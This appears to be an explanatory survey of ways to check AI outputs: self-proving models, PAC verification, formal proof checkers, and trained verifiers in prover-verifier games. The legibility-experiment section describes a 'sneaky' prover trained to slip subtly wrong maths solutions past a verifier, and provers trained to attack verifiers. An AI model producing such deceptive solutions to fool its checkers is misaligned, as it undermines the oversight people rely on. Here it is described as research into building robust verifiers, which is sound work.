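# Orr Paradise's self-proving models compared with other ways of checking AI outputs

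## What a self-proving model guarantees

A self-proving model is a machine-learning model that answers a question and then proves to a separate checking program that the answer is correct. The proof applies to that particular answer, whereas an accuracy score is the share of sample questions the model got right. A user who knows that a model is 99% accurate still can't tell whether the answer in front of her is correct. In *Self-Proving Models* (2026), a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, Paradise distinguishes average-case trust, which concerns a model's overall accuracy, from worst-case trust, which concerns each answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that even a 99.9% score means a thousand failures per million queries. They also found that several capable language models fail systematically on some school-mathematics problems, so a user who asks those kinds of questions can fare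 much worse than the average.

Orr Paradise, a postdoctoral fellow at the Swiss university EPFL, developed self-proving models with Noga Amit, Guy Rothblum of Apple and Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped invent the interactive proofs they are based on. The four posted their paper in May 2024 as *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, presented it at workshops at the machine-learning conference ICML that year, and published it at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

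### Provers and verifiers

An interactive proof is a question-and-answer protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks the prover questions, usually chosen with some randomness, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Goldwasser and her co-authors introduced these protocols in 1985 as a more general way of communicating a proof, according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025).

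The protocol must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept every true claim. Soundness means that any prover has at most a small probability, called the soundness error *s*, of getting the verifier to accept a false claim. Randomness helps because a dishonest prover can't prepare consistent false answers to questions it can't predict. The verifier must also run quickly, ideally with less work than solving the problem from scratch.

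A theorem from 1990, known as IP = PSPACE, shows that an efficient verifier can check any claim in this way if a computer could settle it using memory polynomial in the claim's length. The honest prover in that theorem may need an enormous amount of computing time, which matters for self-proving models because a model has to be trained to act as the prover.

AI safety researchers face a similar division between a strong party they do not trust and a weak one they do. They use the term scalable oversight for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. The 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that drafts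 long legal contracts. To grade a single draft for training, a person would have to read every passage carefully.

A program checks a self-proving model's answers, so someone must be able to write an algorithm for verifying that an answer is correct. Nobody can do this for most legal work. In his research summary on the EPFL AI Center's *Postdoctoral Fellows* page, Paradise says the method is meant for domains with formal specifications, and he names code generation and circuit design as areas where errors have serious consequences.

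### Verifiability and correctness

Take a task in which each input *x* has one correct answer, and a probability distribution μ over the inputs that turn up in practice. Fix a verifier *V* that is complete and sound for claims of the form "the correct answer to *x* is *y*". The model receives *x* and commits itself to an answer *y*. It then takes the prover's role, replying to *V*'s questions for a fixed number of rounds, after which *V* accepts or rejects *y*. The model's Verifiability is the probability that this ends well:

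Verifiability = Pr[*V* accepts *y* after questioning the model], with *x* drawn from μ and *y* from the model.

Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if its Verifiability is at least β. The whole procedure runs on each answer separately when somebody uses the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with the more common use of verification as a training tool.

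High Verifiability implies high accuracy, and the argument is short. When *V* accepts, either the answer is right or it is wrong and *V* has made a mistake. By soundness, the second case has probability at most *s*. So β ≤ Pr[the answer is correct] + *s*, or

Pr[the answer is correct] ≥ β − *s*.

A model that convinces a verifier with a 1% soundness error on 96% of inputs must be right on at least 95% of them.

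That bound is only an average, and a test set would have supplied a similar one. The new part is soundness, which covers every input, including those μ would never produce, and every prover, including a model trained to deceive. Soundness is a property of *V* alone, so one can prove it before training any model. Verifiability depends on the particular model and input distribution, so engineers have to measure it. Chen and colleagues describe the combination as standard soundness with a relaxed, distributional form of completeness. If the inputs shift, or an adversary picks them, the model may stop producing valid proofs and leave the user without a verified answer, but she still has the same protection against accepting a wrong one.

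The definition also covers tasks with several acceptable answers, or with better and worse ones. Instead of a single correct answer, it uses a loss function that scores each answer from 0 (fully correct) to 1, and a threshold λ. The honest prover must be able to convince *V* of any answer with loss 0, and *V* must reject, except with probability *s*, any answer with loss above λ. The definition doesn't guarantee acceptance or rejection for answers whose loss is above 0 but at most λ. Acceptance therefore certifies that an answer's loss is at most λ, not that the answer is fully correct.

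### A proof for the greatest common divisor

The paper's worked example is the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two numbers. For inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and a proposed answer *y*, the proof is a pair of integers *z*₁ and *z*₂, called Bézout coefficients. The verifier accepts if *z*₁*x*₁ + *z*₂*x*₂ = *y* and *y* divides both inputs.

Paradise uses the inputs 92 and 78. The model answers 2 and gives −11 and 13 as its proof. The verifier computes −11·92 + 13·78 = −1012 + 1014 = 2, confirms that 2 divides both 92 and 78, and accepts.

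Suppose the model had answered 1. That number divides both inputs, but 92 and 78 are even, so any sum of their multiples is also even and no pair of coefficients can give 1. If the model had answered 4, valid coefficients would exist (−22 and 26, for example), but 4 does not divide 78. For any pair of positive integers, the GCD divides every sum *z*₁*x*₁ + *z*₂*x*₂, so a positive *y* of that form must be at least the GCD. If *y* also divides both inputs, it can be at most the GCD, so it must equal the GCD. A wrong answer therefore has no valid proof, and the soundness error is exactly 0.

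The verifier checks a proof with two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. It asks no questions and uses no randomness; the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. This is about the simplest kind of interactive proof. Computing a GCD is also easy with Euclid's algorithm. The experiments therefore test whether a model can learn to prove its answers, but not whether the method works on problems where checking answers is much less work than solving them, or where the verifier has to ask questions.

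### Training a model to prove

An ordinary model that computes GCDs cannot produce Bézout coefficients until it learns to. The paper offers two training methods and a refinement of the first.

Transcript Learning trains a model to imitate an honest prover. The developers run the prover against the verifier on many inputs and record transcripts containing the prover's answer, the verifier's questions and the prover's replies. They then train the model to predict the answer and replies token by token, as in ordinary language-model training. Each update raises the probability that the model reproduces the honest transcript. Because the verifier always accepts honest transcripts, this probability is a lower bound on the model's Verifiability.

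Zhao and Kang's *Self-proving LLM (contd.)* (2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Paradise, gives efficiency as the reason to train a model to copy an existing honest prover. The honest prover must handle the hardest inputs, while the model only needs to handle those that tend to come up, and may do so with less computation. Where running the honest prover takes too much computation, developers can sometimes work backwards, generating a problem together with its proof. For example, it is hard to factor *p* − 1 for a large prime *p*, but easy to multiply known primes together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill.

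The refinement adds intermediate steps to the transcripts, much as a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For 92 and 78, Euclid's algorithm produces the remainders 14, 8, 6 and 2, each of which is a combination of the inputs: 14 = 92 − 78, 8 = −5·92 + 6·78, 6 = 6·92 − 7·78, and 2 = −11·92 + 13·78. The model learns to write out some of this working before the final pair of coefficients. A filter then removes the working, so the verifier receives only the proof.

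Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF) does not need the honest prover. The model answers a question and attempts a proof, and the learner, which has the verifier's code, simulates the verifier. The learner adjusts the model only if the verifier accepts, making that transcript more likely. On average, these adjustments follow the gradient of Verifiability. A model that never produces a valid proof never receives a useful signal, so developers first train it with some Transcript Learning. Training language models on rewards from automatic checks has since become common, mostly with checks that have no proof of soundness.

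The paper proves convergence for Transcript Learning. If the model family contains a good enough prover and some smoothness conditions hold, a number of samples proportional to *C*²/ε² is enough to reach an expected Verifiability of at least 1 − ε, where *C* bounds the number of tokens in the proof. Halving the proof length therefore cuts the sample bound to a quarter. But the theorem also assumes that the probability of reproducing the honest transcript is a concave function of the model's parameters, which roughly means it has a single peak, and this does not hold in general for deep neural networks. It seems best to treat the theorem as an argument for short proofs and to rely on experiments for evidence that training works. RLVF has no convergence theorem, and Paradise still listed its theory as work in progress in March 2026.

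### The experiments

Amit and colleagues trained a small GPT-style transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of integers up to 10,000. They tested it on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data and measured how often it gave the right GCD and how often the verifier accepted its proof. The last column below is the difference between these two rates.

| Training method | Correct | Verifiability | Correct but unproved |
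|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5 points |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6 points |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6 points |

Learning to prove lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. The differences in accuracy among the three self-proving models are too small to mean much with 1,000 test pairs. The differences in Verifiability are large, and the model trained with annotation scored by far the highest. Training with annotation was also much faster. Each run in the study of annotation length took about 75 minutes on a single graphics processor, while the one RLVF run took a month and four days.

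Longer annotations gave better results. At every annotation length, the models proved more answers than they could have by only carrying out Euclid's steps one after another. The researchers calculated that limit as the share of pairs for which the algorithm finishes within the annotated number of steps.

Another experiment varied the base in which the model reads and writes numbers. Across 68 bases, Verifiability was a few percentage points higher in those with more distinct prime factors. The verifier's soundness is the same in every base. A user would probably not expect the base to affect the chance of getting a proof, so the result illustrates how much Verifiability is an empirical matter.

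All of this concerns one arithmetic task, and each new verifier currently needs its own model.

### Rejections and retries

Because the soundness error is 0 in the GCD system, every answer the verifier accepted was correct. A rejection means the user has no proof, but it is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The annotated model gave the right GCD 98.6% of the time and proved it 96.0% of the time, so 2.6% of its answers were correct but lacked a valid proof. These made up nearly two thirds of the 4.0% of answers that the verifier rejected. With plain Transcript Learning, about 97% of the rejected answers were correct.

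A user whose answer is rejected can ask again. If the soundness error *s* is 0, this is harmless, because any answer the verifier eventually accepts will be correct. But most interactive proofs have some soundness error, so each retry may lead the verifier to accept a wrong answer. If *s* is 1% and the model gives twenty wrong answers in a row to a hard question, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of them can be as high as 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Soundness limits how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, but not what fraction of accepted answers are wrong. If a model is always wrong on some question, every answer the verifier accepts for that question is wrong, and with enough retries it will probably accept one.

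The verifier can reduce this risk by repeating the check on each answer and accepting only if every run succeeds. Each run needs fresh random questions, because soundness depends on the prover not knowing them in advance. Two runs reduce a 1% error to 0.01%, and the risk of accepting at least one of twenty wrong answers from 18% to about 0.2%. An honest prover still convinces the verifier every time, but a trained model that succeeds only most of the time has to succeed twice, so its Verifiability may fall.

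## Verifiers proved sound: checking a model's accuracy and checking formal proofs

Self-proving models get their guarantee from a verifier that somebody wrote by hand and proved sound. PAC verification and formal proof checking use the same kind of verifier to check different claims. In PAC verification, the prover claims that a trained model is about as accurate as it could be. In formal proof checking, the claim is a statement in a formal language, such as a theorem or a property of a program.

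### Verifying a model's accuracy

In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a lecture at MIT, Shafer (2026) introduces the problem with a buyer who is offered a machine-learning model for $1,000,000 and finds that it is 80% accurate on a validation set. Whether the buyer should pay depends on the best accuracy achievable on the task, since 80% is close to that limit on some tasks and poor on others. She could estimate the limit by collecting a large dataset and training her own model, but then she wouldn't need the seller's.

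The seller could use a cryptographic protocol to prove that he ran the training program as promised. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues explain in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020) that this isn't enough, because he may have used skewed data, or a faultless training run may have produced a bad model. They proposed PAC verification, which checks the quality of the model however the seller arrived at it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of learning from examples.

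Let *D* be the distribution of labelled examples (*x*, *y*) that the buyer cares about, where each label *y* is 0 or 1. The loss *L*(*h*) of a model *h* is the probability that *h* mislabels an example drawn from *D*. Fix a class *H* of models, and let Opt be the lowest loss that models in *H* can achieve. A protocol PAC-verifies *H* if, for every distribution *D*, every tolerance ε and every failure probability δ:

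- Completeness: after talking to the honest prover, the verifier outputs a model with *L*(*h*) ≤ Opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: after talking to any prover, however powerful, the verifier either rejects or outputs a model with *L*(*h*) ≤ Opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the basic version, the prover and the verifier each draw their own random examples from *D*. The verifier has to trust her own sample, but not anything the prover sends. The protocol is worth running only if she needs less data, or data that is easier to get, than she would need to learn a model herself.

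The buyer can easily estimate *L*(*h*) by trying the model on roughly 1/ε² examples and counting the mistakes. The number of examples she needs doesn't grow with the complexity of *H*. If she knows that some model in *H* makes no mistakes, this estimate is enough. Otherwise she also has to estimate Opt, which depends on every model in the class, and the prover helps her do that.

### A protocol for cut-offs

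Suppose each model in *H* diagnoses a disease whenever a blood measurement reaches some cut-off. The seller offers a cut-off with 15% loss. Its mistakes are sick people below the cut-off (7.5% of the population) and healthy people at or above it (another 7.5%).

Any higher cut-off misses all the sick people that this one misses, and any lower cut-off flags all the healthy people that this one flags, so every cut-off has a loss of at least 7.5%. The seller's model therefore has at most twice the loss of the best one. The seller sends the cut-off and the two percentages, and the buyer checks them against a small sample of her own. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a certificate of loss. It gives a weaker guarantee than the definition above, with 2·Opt in place of Opt.

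Verifying a model takes fewer examples than learning it when the model has many parts. Suppose the range of inputs is divided into *d* sections, each with its own cut-off. Learning such a model takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, which is also the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The seller now sends *d* certificates. The buyer would lose her advantage if she estimated every percentage separately, so she runs an identity tester, an algorithm that decides whether a sample came from a fully described distribution. It needs only about √*d* examples, roughly because it can look for coincidences between examples, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. For *d* = 10,000, verifying takes about 100 examples and learning about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

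Goldwasser and colleagues prove that learning a model to within a factor of 2 also takes about *d* examples, and so does estimating Opt without a prover. The gap therefore does not come from the looser factor of 2.

They also give a protocol in which the verifier needs a weaker kind of data than the prover. The prover can ask for the label of any input he chooses, while the verifier sees only random examples. The protocol works for functions with few non-zero Fourier coefficients, which include decision trees. Researchers widely believe that learning this class from random examples alone is infeasible, so the verifier runs a learning algorithm that needs chosen labels and asks the prover to look them up. She designs her questions so that she already knows the answers to a random subset of them from her own examples. The prover can't tell which ones, so he can't lie often without getting caught.

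### How much verification can save

For some classes, verifying a model takes almost as many examples as learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues build such a class by taking about *d*² inputs and randomly choosing a collection of models that each label exactly half of the inputs 0. They then consider a distribution in which every true label is 1, so every model is wrong on half of the inputs, and the best one makes its mistakes on the rarest inputs. To recognise it, the verifier has to learn which inputs are rare, which takes about *d* examples. Learning a model also takes about *d*, up to logarithmic factors. The bound for verification assumes that the verifier must output a model from the class.

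*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2023) proves that, for every class of models, the verifier needs at least on the order of √*d*/ε² examples, even if the prover knows the distribution completely. The proof uses *d* inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the labels are coin flips, no model has a loss below 50%. If each label leans slightly towards 0 or 1, the best model has a loss of 50% minus ε. A verifier has to tell these cases apart, and an earlier result in statistics shows that this takes that many examples. So verification can reduce the dependence on *d* to its square root, but no further.

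They also found a protocol with this dependence on *d* and without the factor of 2. Its models label a number between 0 and 1 as positive if it lies in one of *d* intervals. The prover cuts the range into *d*/ε pieces, each holding a share ε/*d* of the population, and reports how the labels divide within each piece. This summary is detailed enough to find a nearly optimal model, because a union of *d* intervals has at most 2*d* endpoints, and moving each one to the edge of its piece changes the prediction for at most about 2ε of the population. The verifier runs an identity tester on the summary, using on the order of √*d*/ε²·⁵ examples. Ordinary learning takes about *d*/ε² examples. The protocol reduces that number for the verifier, but the honest prover needs far more, about *d*²/ε⁴.

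Neither protocol applies directly to large neural networks, because usually nobody can prove that training finds a nearly optimal one. Mutreja and Shafer therefore offer a second definition, in which the verifier checks that the model is about as good as the average output of a particular training algorithm. They give protocols for algorithms that access the data only through certain kinds of statistical query.

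Other researchers have extended the method. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Gur, Jahanara and colleagues developed general tools and used them to verify several classes of Boolean functions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) establishes a mild equivalence between PAC verification and a form of identity testing, which suggests that the use of identity testers in both protocols above is not a coincidence.

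Related work verifies properties of the data itself. In *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, Herman and Rothblum (2025) give a protocol for any property that a computer could decide in polynomial time from a full description of the distribution. For properties that take a nearly linear number of samples to test, the protocol gives a quadratic speedup over repeating the analysis. It is an argument system, so it is sound only against provers with limited computing power, whereas a self-proving model's verifier is sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

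These protocols can still require a lot of data. If a dataset has *k* possible values, the buyer must already hold about √*k* samples from the dataset she is considering. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, say this assumption is often unrealistic. No protocol can avoid it when the seller claims that the data are uniform, meaning that all *k* values are equally likely. But buyers rarely want uniform data. Canonne and colleagues show that a seller can prove that the data are far from uniform to a buyer with a constant number of samples, however large *k* is. Without a prover, the same test takes about *k*/log *k* samples. The amount of data a verifier needs can thus depend heavily on whether the prover must prove a property or its opposite.

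### An average and a single answer

A chip company might use a model to decide whether two circuit designs always behave the same way, after verifying that the model's error is about 1% on circuits like the company's. If the model then reports that two designs are equivalent, the 1% figure doesn't establish that this report is right. A self-proving model could establish it by proving that the two designs are equivalent. However, that proof is no evidence about the next pair, which needs its own proof and may not get one. Amit and colleagues draw the same distinction between their models and PAC verification.

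PAC verification has an advantage when people can label examples but can't write down what makes a label correct. No one has an algorithm that proves a photograph shows a melanoma, but a hospital can collect photographs with diagnoses and verify a model's average accuracy on them. The guarantee depends on those diagnoses being right and on future patients resembling past ones.

### Checking formal proofs

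Software engineers have long proved properties of programs, for instance that a sorting routine puts every possible list in order. Researchers also prove properties of neural networks, such as that small changes to a given image never change the label the network gives it. Such a proof covers every input it specifies, including those the system has not yet received. But it requires analysing the program or network itself, which becomes very hard for a network with billions of parameters.

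A model that writes proofs avoids the difficulty, because nobody needs to analyse the model. The model outputs a proof in a formal language, and a program accepts or rejects the proof. Lean, a programming language and proof checker widely used by mathematicians, tests each step against fixed logical rules. Dafny checks that a program meets its specification, often using annotations such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats.

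The two kinds of proof can also be combined. If a model writes a sorting routine and a proof that the routine works on every list, the user only has to check the proof once, because it covers every answer the routine will give. The proof doesn't cover the next routine the model writes.

Amit and colleagues argue that theorem-proving models are self-proving models built for particular proof systems. Their examples include models that write proofs in Lean, Coq or Metamath, and AlphaGeometry, which proves olympiad geometry problems. In these models, the input is a formal statement, the answer is that the statement is true, and the proof is a single message. The verifier is the proof checker, and its soundness error is 0 if its logic is consistent and its code has no bugs. Verifiability is the share of statements for which the model finds a proof the checker accepts, which is what theorem-proving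 benchmarks usually report.

Formal proof checking fits the completeness requirement less well. The definition requires an honest prover that can convince an efficient verifier of every correct answer, but some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, and others have only enormously long ones. Meeting the requirement means restricting the inputs to statements with reasonably short proofs.

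### What interaction adds to a written proof

Interaction lets a verifier check claims for which nobody knows a short written proof. The standard example is the claim that two graphs, or networks of points and lines, differ in more than the names of their points. A prover can show that two graphs match by writing down which point corresponds to which, but no one knows a comparably short proof that works in general for showing that they differ.

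An interactive proof can show that two graphs differ by more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph carries no information about the verifier's choice, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. Over 24 rounds, a prover making a false claim answers correctly every time with probability 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million.

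An interactive proof loses some of the convenience of a written one. The soundness error is small but not 0, and the verifier must keep her choices secret until the prover has answered. The transcript also convinces only the person who asked the questions, because anyone who reads it later has to trust that the prover didn't know the choices beforehand. Anyone who receives a Lean proof can check it again themselves.

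### The specification problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the Lean version of this proof as an example of the new division of labour, in which AI agents search for a proof and Lean checks it. With the Lean proof, a mathematician doesn't have to trust the agents or follow their reasoning.

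She still has to read the theorem, because Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what a reader takes it to mean. Mathematicians can state the problem with or without an outside force acting on the fluid, and each version needs its own theorem. Someone who had only heard that "the equations blow up" might not know which version Lean had checked.

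This is the specification problem, and it can be much worse than a missing qualification. Suppose an engineer specifies a sorting routine by requiring only that its output be in order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a checker will accept a valid proof that it does. The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a greatest common divisor verifier that only tested whether the answer divides both numbers would accept 1 as the answer for every input. A specification with contradictory assumptions is worse still, because any conclusion can be proved from them.

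Self-proving models have this problem too. Amit and colleagues define soundness relative to a ground-truth function that determines the correct answers, and a person has to write a verifier for the right function. The main defence is that a specification is usually much shorter than a proof, so people can study it closely and try it on examples. They lose some of that protection if they let a model translate their question into formal language and don't check the translation.

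Specifications get harder to write as they move away from mathematics. In his 2026 lecture, Paradise cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, when he explains why a user might want a verifier between herself and a model. The paper calls for a verifier that produces an auditable proof that an AI system meets a safety specification. The proof also needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. While a self-proving model's verifier only has to establish that an answer is correct, this verifier has to establish that the consequences of the system's actions are acceptable. Its proof is only as good as the world model and the definition of "acceptable" that people have given it. Engineers can often write both down for a circuit, but no one knows how to do so for an AI system that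 advises a government.

### One model for many verifiers

The 2024 training methods produce a separate model for each verifier. Paradise asks whether a single model could serve a class of verifiers. It would receive a question and a description of the verifier, answer the question, and prove to that verifier that the answer is correct. He compares this to a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks.

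Lean is one route, because many different tasks can be stated as theorems for the same checker. A model that was good at Lean could prove answers to all of them, although somebody would still have to write a specification for each task. Paradise's plans include a project with Thomas Bourgeat on specialised languages based on Lean.

Merlin-Bench, which Shu and colleagues released in November 2026, provides some evidence on how far existing models can already do this. It has 100 tests in which an AI agent must act as the prover, drawn from 15 families of problems, each with its own proof system. In 36 tests the agent submits a single written certificate, in 40 it answers several rounds of questions, and in 24 it writes proofs for Lean, Dafny or DRAT, a format for proving that a logical formula has no solution. The agent gets a description of the problem and the rules for messages, and can write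 and run code. It has ten minutes and one attempt.

All the claims in the tests are true, so the scores measure how often an agent can prove a true claim. Shu and colleagues prove that the multi-round protocols have a soundness error below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million.

They tested ten models. The table gives the number of tests passed by five of them.

| Model | Single certificate (36) | Several rounds (40) | Lean, Dafny, DRAT (24) | Total (100) |
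|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

The models differ most on the multi-round tests, where part of the difficulty is carrying out the protocol. Seven of Sol's 16 failures and 18 of Terra's 31 involved practical errors in following the protocol or managing time and tools. When Shu and colleagues gave Terra practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, it passed 14 tests instead of 9. Advice on the general mathematical approach left the score at 9, while a strategy for the particular problem raised it to 22.

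Skill at proving also seems to carry over from one verifier to another. Shu and colleagues had Sol write a study guide based on its attempts at the first two groups of tests, and gave the guide to Terra before a larger set of 48 Lean, Dafny and DRAT tasks. Terra's pass rate was 51%, compared with 36% when it used a guide written without those attempts. Sol improved from 65% to 73% with its own guide, but its results varied so much over three runs that this gain may be partly luck. On two outside benchmarks the changes were small, and one of Sol's scores fell slightly.

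These results are encouraging for Paradise's idea because general-purpose agents read the rules of 15 proof systems and produced accepted proofs in many of them, without separate training for each verifier. However, Shu and colleagues kept only tests that Sol could pass with the reference solution and that at least one weaker model failed. The scores therefore depend on how they chose the tests and don't estimate Verifiability on questions that people actually ask.

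The agents also relied heavily on code. On 18 of the single-certificate tests, Sol's passes fell from 12 to 2 without tools, and Terra's fell from 10 to 2. So the prover was often a program the agent had written a few minutes earlier. Because the verifier is sound, the user doesn't need to inspect that program or the agent that wrote it.

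## Verifiers without a proof of soundness: trained judges and automatic rewards

No one can write a provably sound program that decides whether a paragraph of reasoning is valid, or whether a piece of code does what a customer asked for in plain English. Researchers can instead train a model to do the checking. This verifier has no proof of soundness, so they train it to resist false proofs, then attack it themselves to measure how well it does. An attack can find a false proof that the verifier accepts, but a failed attack doesn't show that none exists.

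### Prover–verifier games

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed training a verifier and a prover against each other. The verifier is a limited neural network that has to answer a yes-or-no question, and the prover is a more powerful network that sends it a message. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the correct answer is. Both networks are therefore rewarded for the same outcome when the correct answer is yes. When it is no, training rewards the prover for misleading the verifier, so the verifier gets practice at rejecting false proofs.

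The outcome depends on which network commits to its strategy first. At an equilibrium, the second network's strategy is its best response to the first's, and the first network's strategy is the best one given how the second will respond. If the verifier goes first, the prover will exploit any false proof the verifier would accept. The verifier makes no mistakes if it rejects every false proof and leaves the prover a way to prove every true claim, so a strategy that does both is its best. Anil and colleagues prove that, if such a strategy exists, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound proof systems.

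If the prover goes first, the verifier can adapt to whatever messages it sends, so the prover does best by giving the verifier no information. Suppose half the correct answers are yes, and the verifier can't tell which without help. If the messages reveal the answer, the verifier might give "yes" a probability of 99% when it is correct and 1% when it isn't. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to "yes", which averages (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier's best option is to give "yes" a probability of 50%, and the penalty is only 0.69.

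If they choose simultaneously, a complete and sound proof system is an equilibrium, but there are bad equilibria too. For example, the verifier may ignore the prover, which then has no reason to send useful messages. Paradise summarises the three cases in his lecture, for proofs that consist of a single message:

| Who commits first | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Is every complete and sound system an equilibrium? |
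|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | Yes |
| Prover | No | No |
| Neither | No | Yes |

The positive results require the verifier to commit to a strategy before it receives the question. Otherwise it can always give that question's correct answer and never learn to check a proof. Self-proving models meet this requirement because someone writes the verifier before training the prover.

In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign hidden in a 10×10 image, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus sign. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and continued to train the prover against it. Every "yes" from the verifier was still correct. When they instead searched directly for deceptive messages, 99% of its "yes" answers were correct. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover scored 0% on both tests. Accuracy during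 training would not have revealed this weakness, because a verifier can do well by relying on an accidental feature of the prover's messages.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that the result for verifiers that commit first depends on restrictions on the strategies, including that the prover always sends the same message for the same question. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. They make the two equivalent again by letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds and by scoring both networks on their worst-case error, because soundness has to hold for every input.

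They also tested whether a verifier could learn to check code. They took Python programs that solved a programming problem and had a model insert a subtle bug into some of them. GPT-4o mini, the verifier, then had to decide which programs were correct, with GPT-4o as the prover. Questioning one or two provers raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. But the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate when they changed its training to stop it rejecting too many programs, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of interaction. They didn't use their proposed methods for minimising worst-case error in the experiments, and they warn against treating the approach as a guarantee of safety.

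### The legibility experiment

A model trained only to get the right answer can produce solutions that are hard to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those of a less optimised model.

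The researchers then tried to keep the solutions legible by training the model against a small verifier, with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. They divided the problems so that the two models never trained on the same ones. Each round had two steps:

1. They trained a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
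2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that told it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

Any solution that scored below average received a fixed penalty, even if it was correct. The next verifier trained on the sneaky prover's successful tricks, so the prover had to find new ones.

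The sneaky prover's tricks became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the prover worked out Shawna's age correctly but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, and so reached 75 for the father.

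The verifiers became harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to attack them, the provers generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. But training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round.

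The researchers also tested whether people benefited, by giving 75 participants 45 seconds to judge each solution. Participants judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately than those from earlier rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written derivations, and were correct much more often. In a smaller pilot study, people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but flaws in the study's design make this result only suggestive.

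The small verifier thus seems to have been a useful stand-in for a hurried person, at least on easy maths problems. However, OpenAI reports that training for legibility as well as correctness improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively.

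Kim and Lee try to avoid this problem by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a verifier can check it. Training penalises the translator if it changes the solver's answer. In their experiment, 57.0% of the solver's answers and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. They suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

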